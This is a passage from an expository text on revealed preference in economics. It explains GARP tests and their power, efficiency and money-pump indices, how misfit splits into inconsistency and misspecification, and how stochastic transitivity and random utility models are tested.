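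The power of the test depends on the kind of irrational behaviour we assume. On our two budgets, a shopper who picks her shares at random between 0.4 and 0.6, without looking at prices, never violates GARP, while one who always spends four fifths of her money on the more expensive good violates it every time. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) partly addresses this by letting the consumer allocate only a fraction of her spending at random and calculating the power for each fraction. Suppose our shopper splits the rest of her money equally between the two goods. If half of her spending is random, the power falls from 1/9 to 1/36, and if a third or less is random, it is zero.

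### Tolerance for small errors

Many researchers allow some tolerance when they test GARP. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, they treat one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most 95 per cent of what the shopper spent. In Sippel's experiment, this tolerance reduced the number of subjects who violated his strict axioms from 33 of 42 to 4.

Such figures can seem to support utility maximisation. Aurelio Mattei found that less than 6 per cent of Swiss households were inconsistent at this tolerance, and James Cox reported that 37 of the 38 patients in the token study passed at a tolerance of 10 per cent.

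Sippel then simulated 1,000 sets of random purchases for his own experiment, the token study and the American aggregate data. Almost 90 per cent of the random records passed at a tolerance of 5 per cent, and more than 97 per cent at 10 per cent. This was true even of his own budgets, every pair of which crossed. Cox's result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer utility maximisation to random choice.

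A tolerance can remove the test's power to detect random choice. Suppose a shopper has the same budget on two trips, with prices of (1, 1.1) on the first and (1.1, 1) on the second. Random budget shares violate strict GARP about 23 per cent of the time. A tolerance of 5 per cent lowers that rate to 5 per cent, and a tolerance of 10 per cent lowers it to zero, because a bundle from either trip costs at least 91 per cent of the budget at the other trip's prices.

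Sippel argued that the tolerant test cannot distinguish people like his subjects from random choosers, even though the two groups behave quite differently. His subjects consistently avoided some goods even at low prices, and several switched between cola and orange juice depending on which was cheaper.

### Random behaviour as the null hypothesis

In an ordinary GARP test, people count as utility maximisers unless their choices show otherwise, so low power favours the axioms. *Are consumers rational?* proposes instead to take random choice as the null hypothesis, and to accept approximate utility maximisation only if a shopper's purchases are clearly more consistent than random choice would make them.

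The proposed test assumes only that a random shopper draws the proportions in which she combines the goods from some fixed distribution, regardless of prices or her budget. The researcher need not specify that distribution. Any proportions she chose on one trip would then have been equally likely on another, so the researcher shuffles the observed proportions among the budgets in every possible way and measures how close each shuffled record comes to satisfying GARP. If the actual record comes closer than, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the researcher rejects random choice.

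For example, shopper B bought the goods in the ratio 2 to 1 on her first trip and 1 to 2 on her second. If we swap the two ratios and scale the bundles to cost 5, we get (1, 2) and (2, 1), which is what shopper A bought. Under the null hypothesis, A's record and B's are equally likely. B passes GARP and A does not, but since these are the only two arrangements, B would pass half the time by luck.

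A researcher needs at least four trips to reject random choice at the 5 per cent level, because three trips allow only six arrangements, while four allow 24. A GARP test can reject utility maximisation after two trips.

Because of this caution, the test cannot detect some utility maximisers. A shopper who wants left and right shoes and always buys them in equal numbers maximises utility perfectly, but shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so her record can never score better than the shuffled ones. *Are consumers rational?* proves that the power of the test tends to one as observations accumulate, but her case shows that this cannot hold for every utility maximiser.

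Rejecting random choice does not establish the axioms either. A shopper who habitually spends most of her money on whichever good is cheaper, without comparing bundles, could do better than most of the shuffled records.

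## Measuring inconsistency and misfit separately

To tell whether a bad fit comes from inconsistent choices or from the formula, a researcher first measures the misfit that remains under the best-fitting preference ordering of any kind, then measures how much more the formula adds. Both amounts must be in the same unit. Economists often use wasted money, the share of a budget that the shopper could have saved without ending up worse off.

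### Efficiency indices

Afriat's efficiency index measures how close a set of purchases comes to satisfying GARP. For a given number e between 0 and 1, qₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to qₛ only if buying qₛ on trip t would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent on that trip. Lowering e removes comparisons and the contradictions that depend on them. The index is the least upper bound of the values of e at which GARP holds, and one minus the index measures inconsistency. Sippel's tolerance of 5 per cent amounts to testing GARP at e = 0.95.

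Shopper A spent 5 on each trip, and her other bundle would have cost 4. Her two choices contradict each other when 5e is greater than 4. At e = 0.8 the bundles are tied, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.8 and her inconsistency is 0.2. The customer who bought fruit on three days spent 4 each day and could have bought the next bundle in her cycle for 3, so her index is 0.75. Shoppers B and C satisfy GARP and score 1.

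Varian's version allows a different e for each trip and combines the cuts, for example by averaging them. Cutting only one of A's two budgets by slightly more than 20 per cent is enough to remove her contradiction, so her average inconsistency is 0.1.

The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of observations that a researcher must discard for the rest to satisfy GARP. It is 1 for both A and the fruit customer. The index does not depend on the size of a contradiction, so one worth a penny counts as much as one worth half the budget.

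The money-pump index, which Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could earn from a cycle. The trader buys each of A's bundles on the trip when it costs 4 and sells it to her on the trip when she pays 5. He earns 2 in total, a fifth of the 10 she spends.

### Splitting the misfit of a formula

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, use the same unit, the share of spending wasted, to measure how badly a utility function fits a consumer's choices. For each shopping trip, the researcher finds the cheapest bundle, at that trip's prices, that the function ranks at least as high as the one she bought. The waste is the share of her spending that she would have saved by buying that bundle instead. The researcher then combines the wastes from all the trips by averaging them or taking the largest. The misfit of a family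 of functions, such as Cobb–Douglas, is the lowest combined waste that its members can reach or approach.

Halevy and colleagues prove that for the family of all continuous, locally non-satiated functions that rank no bundle below an empty basket, this misfit equals an inconsistency index. It is one minus Afriat's index if the researcher takes the worst trip, and Varian's index if she combines the trips in the way that his index does. For any smaller family,

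misfit of the family = inconsistency of the data + misspecification of the family.

Misspecification is the extra waste that comes from restricting the utility function to a particular family. It cannot be negative, because a family never fits better than a larger one that contains it. Inconsistency does not depend on which utility function is chosen, so the parameters that minimise the total misfit also minimise the misspecification.

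Under Cobb–Douglas utility, the waste has a simple form. Suppose a shopper with budget m spends the share w of it on good 1. Her utility is (wm/p₁)^α · ((1 − w)m/p₂)^(1 − α). If she had spent the share α on good 1 instead, she would have got the most utility her money could buy, (αm/p₁)^α · ((1 − α)m/p₂)^(1 − α). This maximum is proportional to m, so the ratio of the two utilities is the share of her budget that she needed:

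(w/α)^α · ((1 − w)/(1 − α))^(1 − α).

The waste is one minus this share. For our three shoppers, we choose α to make the waste on the worst trip as small as possible.

- Shopper A spent shares of 0.2 and 0.8 on good 1. With α = 0.5, she needed √(0.4 × 1.6) = 0.8 of her budget on each trip, so the waste is 0.2. No utility function of any form can do better. If it ranks (2, 1) at least as high as (1, 2), she could have saved 1 of her 5 on the first trip, and if it ranks (2, 1) lower, she could have saved 1 on the second.
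- Shopper B spent half her money on each good both times. With α = 0.5, she needed all of it, so the waste is 0.
- Shopper C spent everything on good 1 and then everything on good 2. Both bundles have a utility of 0 for every α between 0 and 1, and she could have had that for nothing. The waste is 1.

| Shopper | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
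| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Least squares showed only that Cobb–Douglas fitted both A and C badly. Measuring inconsistency and misfit separately, which the joint test did not do, shows that C only needs a different formula, such as perfect substitutes, while searching for a better formula for A would be pointless.

A's misspecification of zero shows only that no other ordering has a smaller worst-case waste, not that she has Cobb–Douglas preferences. It also depends on scoring her by her worst trip. If we average the two trips instead, her inconsistency is 0.1, but the best Cobb–Douglas function still wastes 0.2 on average, so her misspecification is 0.1. Some other function fits her second trip perfectly and wastes just over 0.2 on the first, and no Cobb–Douglas function can do as well. C's score is sensitive to small purchases. If she had spent 2 per cent of each budget on the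 more expensive good, her misspecification would have been 0.72 instead of 1.

### The 2007 portfolio experiment

Splitting the misfit for real people requires many choices from each of them. *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, by Choi, Fisman and colleagues, describes an experiment that collected 50 choices from each subject. In each round, the subject saw a budget line on a computer screen and clicked on a point to divide tokens between two accounts, x and y. The computer then picked one account at random and paid out only the tokens in it. Each point was therefore a gamble with two possible payoffs, and the slope of the line set the price of tokens in one account in terms of tokens in the other. The computer drew the lines at random, with at least one end at 50 tokens or more and neither end above 100.

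Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 budget lines to see how easily someone could score well by luck. The random choosers' efficiency scores fell as the number of lines rose, so a high score over 50 rounds is much stronger evidence of consistency than one over the ten order sheets of Sippel's experiment. Choi and colleagues interpret the gap between the efficiency score and 1 as an upper limit on the share of wealth that a person wastes by choosing inconsistently.

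Few subjects were perfectly consistent. In the part of the experiment where both accounts were equally likely to pay, 12 of 47 satisfied GARP. But most violations were small. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) reports that more than 80 per cent of the subjects in the 2007 experiment had an efficiency index of at least 0.9.

Halevy and colleagues went back to the 47 subjects and fitted a formula that the economist Faruk Gul had proposed for people who dislike disappointment:

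u = γ · v(larger payoff) + (1 − γ) · v(smaller payoff), with γ = 1/(2 + β).

Here v is the utility of money, which they assumed to be a one-parameter power function or a logarithm. If β is 0, each payoff gets a weight of one half, and the formula reduces to expected utility. A positive β gives the larger payoff less weight, as for someone averse to disappointment, and a negative β gives it more.

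Two subjects show why the split is useful. Subject 320 satisfied GARP, yet even the best-fitting version of the formula implied an average waste of 13.22 per cent, all of it misspecification. Subject 209 violated GARP 114 times, but the total waste was 5.63 per cent, made up of 2.88 points of inconsistency and 2.75 of misspecification. The formula described subject 209 better, but a researcher who kept only subjects who passed GARP would have dropped 209 and kept 320.

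Halevy and colleagues found that expected utility approximated the more general formula well for about 40 per cent of subjects, both in these data and in a later experiment of their own. In a 2013 version of the work, which used only the 2007 data, they had put the figure at about a third, counting expected utility as a good approximation if it raised misspecification by less than 10 per cent. The split was not always reliable, because Varian's index is hard to compute. Of the 35 subjects who violated GARP, they could calculate the index exactly for 22 and approximate it closely for another four, and left out the remaining nine.

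The estimates of β also depended on the measure of misfit. Least squares, which minimises the distance between predicted and observed bundles, sometimes gave a negative β where minimising waste gave a positive one. To see which method predicted better, Halevy and colleagues recruited 203 people, mainly students, and had each of them choose from 22 budget lines. A program fitted the formula to each person's choices by both methods, then constructed nine pairs of portfolios that the two estimates ranked in opposite order. Minimising waste correctly predicted 54 per cent of the 1,827 choices between these portfolios, a small advantage but unlikely to be due to chance. For the 29 people to whom both methods assigned a negative β, it predicted 62.5 per cent. Such people avoid the middle of a budget line, so their choices show little about how they rank the bundles there. Least squares gave 21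 of the 29 a more negative β than minimising waste did, but Halevy and colleagues do not conclude that least squares systematically overstates the taste for risk.

### Expected utility without a formula for the utility of money

The 40 per cent figure still depends on the assumed formula for v. Polisson and colleagues remove this assumption and ask whether any increasing utility of money could make a subject's choices maximise expected utility.

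This looks like an infinite task, since each chosen point has to beat every other point in its budget. Their method reduces it to a finite one. Suppose a subject chose the payoffs (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The amounts that occur, with zero added, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is enough to give these six amounts increasing utilities so that each chosen pair does at least as well as every affordable pair made up of the same amounts. If (1, 6) was affordable when she chose (2, 4), and both payoffs were equally likely, one condition is

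v(2) + v(4) ≥ v(1) + v(6).

A computer can check whether any numbers meet all the conditions. Amounts between the listed ones need no extra conditions, roughly because v can stay almost flat above each listed amount and rise steeply just before the next. Any other affordable pair is then worth barely more than the listed pair just below it, which was also affordable. Since v need not be concave, people who enjoy risk can pass the test.

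Expected utility is much easier to refute than GARP because a single choice can rule it out, while a GARP violation takes at least two. Suppose shopper A's goods were tokens in two equally likely accounts. On her first trip she bought (1, 2) for 5, when (2, 1) would have cost 4. Both bundles offer an even chance of 1 or 2 tokens, so she could have bought the same gamble and had enough left for another token. No expected utility function that increases in money can explain her choice.

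Polisson and colleagues applied the test to the 2007 data and two later experiments of the same kind, measuring violations with Afriat's index. About half of the subjects who came close enough to satisfying GARP also fitted expected utility. In the 2007 experiment, a little over 80 per cent of the students came close enough, so roughly 40 per cent of all the students fitted expected utility. This is in line with Halevy and colleagues' figure, although the two teams used different standards for a good fit. Gul's formula, even with v left free, fitted few subjects that expected utility did not. A more general model, in which people distort probabilities according to how the outcomes rank, did somewhat better. Because the test assumes no functional form for v, failing it is evidence against expected utility itself, subject to the usual assumptions about stable preferences and beliefs.

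### Why no index is both continuous and accurate

In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function rationalises the purchases, and continuous if tiny changes in the data produce only tiny changes in the score.

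In their example, a shopper makes two trips, buying (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and then (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), and spends 12 each time. On the first trip (2, 5) would have cost 9, and on the second (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12. So (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 5), while (2, 5) is revealed preferred to (4, 4), which violates GARP.

If we change her first bundle slightly, to (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)) for some positive whole number n, it still costs 12 at the first prices. At the second prices it costs 12 + 1/n, which is more than she spent on the second trip, so she could not have afforded it then. The changed purchases therefore satisfy GARP for every n, and they approach the original ones as n grows. An accurate index must give the changed purchases a perfect score for every n and the original ones a worse score, so it cannot be continuous. If a continuous index gives the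 changed purchases a perfect score for every n, it must give the original ones a perfect score too, even though they violate GARP.

Chen and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever every cycle in the data contains an exact tie, as the cycle above does at a cost of 12. Afriat's and Varian's indices are continuous and therefore inaccurate. In the example, GARP holds at every e below 1, so Afriat's index is 1 even though GARP fails at e = 1. The Houtman–Maks and money-pump indices are accurate but discontinuous. For the original purchases, the Houtman–Maks index is 1, because one trip must be dropped, and the money-pump index is 3, the trader's profit, but both fall to zero as soon as the bundle moves.

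The indices are still useful despite the theorem. If Afriat's index is below 1, the data contain a cycle without exact ties, and no sufficiently small change in the bundles would remove it. If the index equals 1, the purchases either satisfy GARP or are arbitrarily close to purchases that do, and the exact GARP test can distinguish the two cases. The choice of index matters more when many people in a sample are near the boundary, because an accurate index separates people who behave almost identically and a continuous one does not. Chen and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two kinds of index.

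There may also be no best-fitting utility function. In the example of the two trips, a function that ranks (2, 5) at least as high as (4, 4) implies that she wasted at least 3 of her 12 on the first trip. A function that ranks (4, 4) higher implies some waste on the second, because a bundle slightly smaller than (4, 4) would still have been at least as good as (2, 5) and would have cost less. That waste can be as small as we like but never zero, so for any function there is another that fits better.

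Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for rankings that all sufficiently good functions share. Every function with a worst-case waste below 25 per cent ranks (4, 4) above (2, 5), so they say that she robustly prefers (4, 4). For borderline data like these, the answer can change with the index. But the Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks indices gave broadly similar answers when Chen and colleagues used supermarket records to estimate how much more of other drinks households would need to make up for a 25 per cent cut in soda.

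The theorem does not hold for some narrower classes of preferences. If each record in a series fits a homothetic utility function and the series approaches a limit, the limit fits one too. The same is true of expected utility with a concave utility of money. An index can therefore be both continuous and accurate for these classes. Halevy and colleagues search only within a parametric family, which avoids the problem that there may be no best function.

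Caradonna (2021), in *Preference Regression*, points out that efficiency indices alone do not identify the best-fitting ordering, and proposes asking subjects which of two options they prefer and how much of some good would make up for getting the other. Suppose a subject needs 3 more units of that good to accept the first option in place of the second, and 4 more to accept the second in place of the third. If adding the same number of units to both options never changes which she prefers, she should need 7 to accept the first in place of the third. If she asks for 10, her answers are inconsistent by 3 units. Least squares changes each answer by one unit, to 4, 5 and 9. The size of the changes measures the inconsistency, and the adjusted answers give the best-fitting preferences. The method can also show which axiom contributes most to the misfit, but it needs compensation amounts, which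 purchase records do not contain.

### How many choices a test needs

A shopper may score zero for inconsistency only because the record of purchases is short. To calculate a test's power to detect inconsistency, earlier researchers assumed a particular kind of irrational shopper, usually one who chooses at random. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, do not need this assumption. They ask how many purchases it would take to detect any shopper whose demand differs from that of every utility maximiser by more than some amount ε, on average over prices and budgets.

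They assume that prices and budgets are drawn at random and that demand is not too steep, meaning that when prices and budgets change a little, her purchases change by at most L times as much, where L is a known number. Any demand function that obeys this limit and matches enough of her purchases must then be close to her true one at most other prices. So if her true demand is further than ε from every demand function in the class being tested, a test that rejects the class when none of its functions matches all her purchases will probably reject. The argument works for any class of preferences, including homothetic ones and expected utility. A researcher can fix any two of the sample size, the power and ε, and solve for the third.

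Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving ε multiplies the guaranteed sample size by 32 with two goods and by 128 with four. The required sample grew far more slowly in simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, who added a disturbance that violated Slutsky symmetry to Cobb–Douglas demands for four goods. To detect a disturbance half as large nine times out of ten, the test of utility maximisation needed about 37 per cent more purchases and the test of expected utility about 47 per cent more. Utility maximisation needed the most purchases overall and expected utility the fewest, so with the same number of observations, passing one test can be informative while passing another is nearly worthless as evidence. Prices also varied more in the simulations than they usually do in real data, which made violations easier to find.

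For some classes of preferences, an exact test takes too long to compute, such as a test of whether preferences over food are separable from preferences over everything else. Gauthier and colleagues suggest fitting any demand function that obeys the limit on steepness and measuring how far it departs from a condition that the class implies. For homothetic preferences, for example, demand must rise in a straight line with the budget. Unlike an exact test, this one can reject a shopper who belongs to the class, but the researcher can make that as unlikely as she wants by collecting more data.

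Gauthier and colleagues describe their results as mainly proofs of what finite data can establish, because in practice nobody knows L or the distribution of prices. Some consistent shoppers have no such L. If Shopper C regards the two goods as perfect substitutes, she moves all her money from one to the other as soon as their prices cross, so her demand has no finite limit on its steepness.

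## Testing axioms when the same person chooses differently each time

Someone offered tea or coffee on ten mornings may pick tea on six and coffee on four. Because choices vary in this way, *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defines preference by the probability of choosing one option over another. The axioms describe a fixed ranking and don't imply how often she will pick each drink. She may prefer tea and sometimes choose coffee by mistake, her ranking may change from day to day, or she may have no ranking at all. To test transitivity on her choices, a researcher has to assume a theory of why they vary, and if the test fails, that theory may be wrong rather than transitivity.

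### Random utility and the logit rule

In a random utility model, a person's utility function is drawn anew from a fixed distribution each time she chooses, and she picks the option with the highest utility. If there are finitely many options and no ties, the model is equivalent to assigning a probability to each possible ranking of the options. The probability that she picks x from a menu is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else on the menu. Her choices can vary even though each ranking is complete and transitive. The same model can describe a population in which each person has a fixed ranking but rankings differ between people.

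Researchers who estimate such a model usually add a formula, as they do with the error models of demand estimation. They split the utility of x into a fixed part u(x) and random noise. If the noise is independent across options and follows what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing x from a menu A follows the logit rule:

P(x from A) = exp(γu(x)) / Σ exp(γu(y)), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

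The number γ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If γ is 0, she picks every option equally often, and when it is large, she picks the best one almost every time. If u is 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, and γ is 2, she picks tea about 87 per cent of the time, coffee 12 per cent and juice 2 per cent.

If we divide the probabilities of two options on the same menu, the sum cancels:

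P(x from A) / P(y from A) = exp(γ(u(x) − u(y))).

No other option appears on the right-hand side, so adding or removing other options cannot change the odds between x and y. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, tea is 7.4 times as likely as coffee whether or not juice is on the menu.

Random utility alone does not imply that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Suppose a commuter prefers her car on half of all mornings and the bus on the other half. The bus company then paints half its red buses blue, and she does not care about the colour. She should still drive half the time and take each kind of bus a quarter of the time, so the odds of the car against a red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Logit keeps those odds at 1:1 and predicts that she chooses the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third of the time each. Rejecting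 logit on her choices is therefore not evidence that her preferences are intransitive.

### Three transitive rankings that produce a cycle

Suppose a person's ranking is abc, bca or cab with equal probability, where abc means that a is best and c is worst. The table shows what she picks from each pair.

| Ranking | a or b | b or c | c or a |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
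| cab | a | c | c |
| **Most frequent choice** | a, 2/3 | b, 2/3 | c, 2/3 |

Each ranking is transitive, yet the person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two times in three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in the eighteenth century for majority votes, where each of three voters holds one of the rankings.

Let P(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x over y. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x, z) is too. Our chooser violates it, because P(a, b) and P(b, c) are 2/3 but P(a, c) is 1/3.

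Another test uses the triangle inequality, which for forced choices between two options requires

P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2 for any three options.

A ranking that puts x above y and y above z cannot also put z above x, so every ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons, and an average over rankings can't exceed two either. Our chooser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most that the inequality allows. She therefore passes this test of transitivity, though she fails the other one. This test is right in her case, because we built her choices from transitive rankings. Her choices also violate the logit model, which requires the log-odds around a cycle to add up to zero. A Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logit rule to pairs, would therefore give a, b and c equal scores.

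Someone's choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail the triangle inequality. Suppose she chooses a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, and a over c 51 per cent of the time. Her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.49 is 2.29, which is more than 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. Yet she may always rank a above b above c and sometimes choose by mistake. She would have to make mistakes in one choice in ten between a and b or between b and c, and in almost half of those between a and c, perhaps because a and c differ in too many ways to compare easily. The triangle inequality therefore tests transitivity jointly with the theory that choices vary because rankings change.

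### Tversky's gambles

Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded sectors of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the one more likely to win. Someone who follows this rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder, prefers each gamble to the next but prefers the fifth to the first.

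Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers whose choices in a pilot study had seemed especially prone to intransitivity. Each chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs. He tested weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that, under such conditions, people show consistent and predictable intransitivities.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that all but one of the violations were statistically insignificant. Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his test statistic. Because of how he selected his subjects, even clear violations would have been little evidence of how common intransitivity is. They also would not have shown that any single ranking was intransitive, since a mixture of transitive rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic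 semi-order*, likewise say the controversy arose because his analysis did not allow for different true preference orders.

### Testing for a mixture of rankings

*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data and results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that none of it is unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. The paper holds that a claimed violation needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", so transitivity gets the benefit of the doubt, as it does in an ordinary GARP test.

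*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) also explains how to test for a mixture of rankings. With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies all the triangle inequalities. There are 20 of these for five options. The complete list of conditions grows to 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

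Their data came from 18 people, each of whom chose from three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with other prizes. That gave 54 data sets:

| | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Satisfied both conditions exactly | 34 |
| Significantly violated the triangle inequalities | 2 |
| Significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Significantly violated neither condition | 49 |

If everyone's choices satisfied the condition, a test at the 5 per cent level would still reject about three of 54 data sets by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore conclude that their subjects' choices fit transitive preferences by either standard.

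With three options, the triangle inequalities allow two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. With five options, the triangle inequalities allow only 5 per cent. But these figures do not measure a test's power to detect random choice. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair chooses each option with probability 1/2, so she satisfies both conditions, and more data will not help these tests detect her. Her choices fit a mixture in which all rankings are equally likely, although she may have no ranking.

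Counting cycles would not solve this problem. With five options, a coin-tosser who chooses once from each pair has 1,024 equally likely patterns of choices, and 904 of them, or 88 per cent, contain a cycle. Some researchers have called preferences intransitive only when cycles occurred more often than random choice would produce. By that standard, the coin-tosser counts as transitive. Others wanted to support regret theory, which predicts cycles in one direction, and checked only whether the predicted cycle was more common than its reverse. The predicted cycle can be the more common one even when both are rare. Regenwetter and colleagues looked at 24 experimental conditions that researchers had cited in support of regret theory, and in every one they rejected the hypothesis that at least half of the people showed the predicted cycle.

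The design also leaves completeness untested, because people had to choose one gamble from every pair. If the data had violated the triangle inequalities, people's preferences might still have been transitive without being strict rankings. Strict rankings make up only 120 of the 154,303 transitive relations on five options.

### Changing rankings or errors

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum, in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), objects that the test assumes a person samples anew from her mixture of preferences on each choice. We can see why this matters by comparing our chooser with three rankings to a man who always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, but has a one in three chance of picking the wrong option on each choice. Like her, he picks a over b, b over c and c over a two times in three. If she draws a new ranking for each choice and his errors are independent,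 their records have exactly the same probability distribution, so no amount of data on pairs could tell us which of them has transitive preferences.

We could easily tell the two apart if she kept one ranking for a whole block of questions. Her choices within a block would then never form a cycle, whereas his would a third of the time. If we asked the same question twice within a block, she would always repeat her answer, and he would change his 44 per cent of the time.

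Birnbaum and his collaborators use a model of this second kind. In it, each person has fixed preferences and makes independent errors, which may be more frequent for some pairs of options than for others. Researchers can estimate the error rate by repeating a question, because a person who errs with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). If the two answers differ 18 per cent of the time, the error rate is 10 per cent. Researchers can then test whether cycles occur more often than such errors would produce.

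Regenwetter and colleagues report that these studies also found transitive rankings, with estimated error rates from a few per cent to more than 20 per cent. They object that the approach may make people look very unreliable, because it treats anyone who chooses option *a* about half the time as often making errors. The two camps disagree about why choices vary but largely agree that the rankings behind them are transitive. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), replications by both camps failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern of intransitive choices.

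Other psychologists still defend Tversky's conclusion. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues reviewed six replications of the gambling task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. They explain this with a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, such as prize against prize and chance against chance, and then combine the differences. The model can produce transitive or intransitive choices, depending on how much weight a person gives to small and large differences. A mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same violations, but it gives no reason to expect the cycle to run in the direction Tversky predicted.

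Errors and changing preferences may also occur together. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) separates them by minimising a weighted sum of the number of rankings and the number of choices that none of those rankings explains. Her example is a version of Luce and Raiffa's restaurant, where diners prefer difficult dishes when frogs' legs are on the menu and easy ones otherwise, and sometimes choose wrongly. A single ranking explains 47 per cent of their choices, so an analyst who allowed only one would treat the rest as errors. Two rankings explain 93 per cent, a third adds only 3 points, and explaining every choice takes six. The small gain from the third ranking suggests that there are two, which is correct. The method works only if people have few rankings and those rankings imply clearly different choices.

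Whether purchases count as utility maximisation can also depend on what we assume about errors. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) studied data from an experiment in which the ordinary GARP test rejects most subjects. They assumed no formula for utility and required only that errors average zero. They could not reject utility maximisation when they assumed that subjects misperceived prices, but they strongly rejected it for the same choices when they assumed that subjects saw prices correctly and made mistakes when choosing quantities. To decide between the two results, we would need separate evidence about the errors, for example from asking subjects to read the prices back.

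### A test on British households

National surveys often question different households every year, so a researcher cannot check any one household against GARP. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether a population could consist entirely of consistent shoppers, with no limit on how their tastes differ.

The two budgets of shoppers A, B and C show how this is possible. With prices of (1, 2) and then (2, 1), a shopper violates GARP, ties aside, if she spends less than a third of her money on good 1 the first time and more than two thirds the second. Suppose we survey different people each time, and find that 60 per cent of the first sample spend less than a third on good 1 and 60 per cent of the second spend more than two thirds. If both samples represent the same population, at least 20 per cent of people must do both, and so violate GARP.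 The population is therefore consistent with random utility only if the two percentages add up to at most 100.

That condition can miss many violations. If 40 per cent of people behaved like shopper A, who violates GARP, and nobody else made either of A's choices, the percentages would add up to only 80. The population would pass, because the same survey results could come from two separate groups of consistent shoppers.

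With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye divide each one into patches. All bundles in a patch lie on the same side of every other budget, so choosing any of them reveals the same preferences. A computer lists every pattern of choices, with one patch from each budget, that doesn't create a cycle. Random utility holds if the observed frequencies are a weighted average of these patterns. If they aren't, the researcher measures their distance from the nearest such average and resamples the data to see whether chance could explain that distance.

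The test assumes that everyone prefers more to less, that the distribution of tastes stays the same over the years being compared, and that all households face the same prices in any one year. It doesn't require a formula for utility or limit how tastes vary between people. Combining many products into a few broad goods requires a further assumption about the structure of preferences over them. Richer households may have different tastes, so Kitamura and Stoye use household income to correct for a link between tastes and total spending.

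They applied the test to 26,341 observations from the British Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, all from households with a car and at least one child. They compared blocks of seven or eight consecutive years at each year's median spending, first with three broad goods (food, other nondurable goods, and services) and then with four or five. The longest list contained 336,467 consistent patterns.

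In only eight of the 75 tests they report did the choice frequencies fit random utility exactly. In the other 67, the frequencies lay outside the permitted range, but never significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.13). Kitamura and Stoye suggest that small violations were so common because of sampling error. When two budgets are nearly the same, the two percentages that must not exceed 100 in total come close to it even in a consistent population, so sampling error often pushes the estimated total just over. In one such case it was 100.6 per cent.

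They acknowledge that this raises doubts about the test's power. In simulations with three budgets, the test detected one violating population 33 per cent of the time with 100 observations per budget and 98 per cent with 1,000. The same kind of test rejected stable preferences between singles and couples, as described earlier, so it can find violations in real data. But the British result supports only the claim that the population could consist of consistent households, not the claim that individual households were consistent.

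### When the logistic assumption has content

Many economists use a logistic distribution differently when the options have a natural order, such as the bundles along a budget line. In an ordered logit model, each person has a type, types follow a logistic distribution, and higher types choose options further along in the order. Apesteguia and Ballester (2022), in *Choice-Based Foundations of Ordered Logit*, prove that the logistic assumption by itself places no testable restriction on choices in this model.

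The test looks at one percentile at a time. For the 25th percentile, the researcher finds the point on each budget line below which a quarter of the choices lie, and treats these points as the choices of one imaginary person. The data fit an ordered logit model if and only if, at every percentile, the imaginary person's choices fit some permitted utility function. With two goods and utility functions of the usual shape, this means each imaginary person must satisfy WARP.

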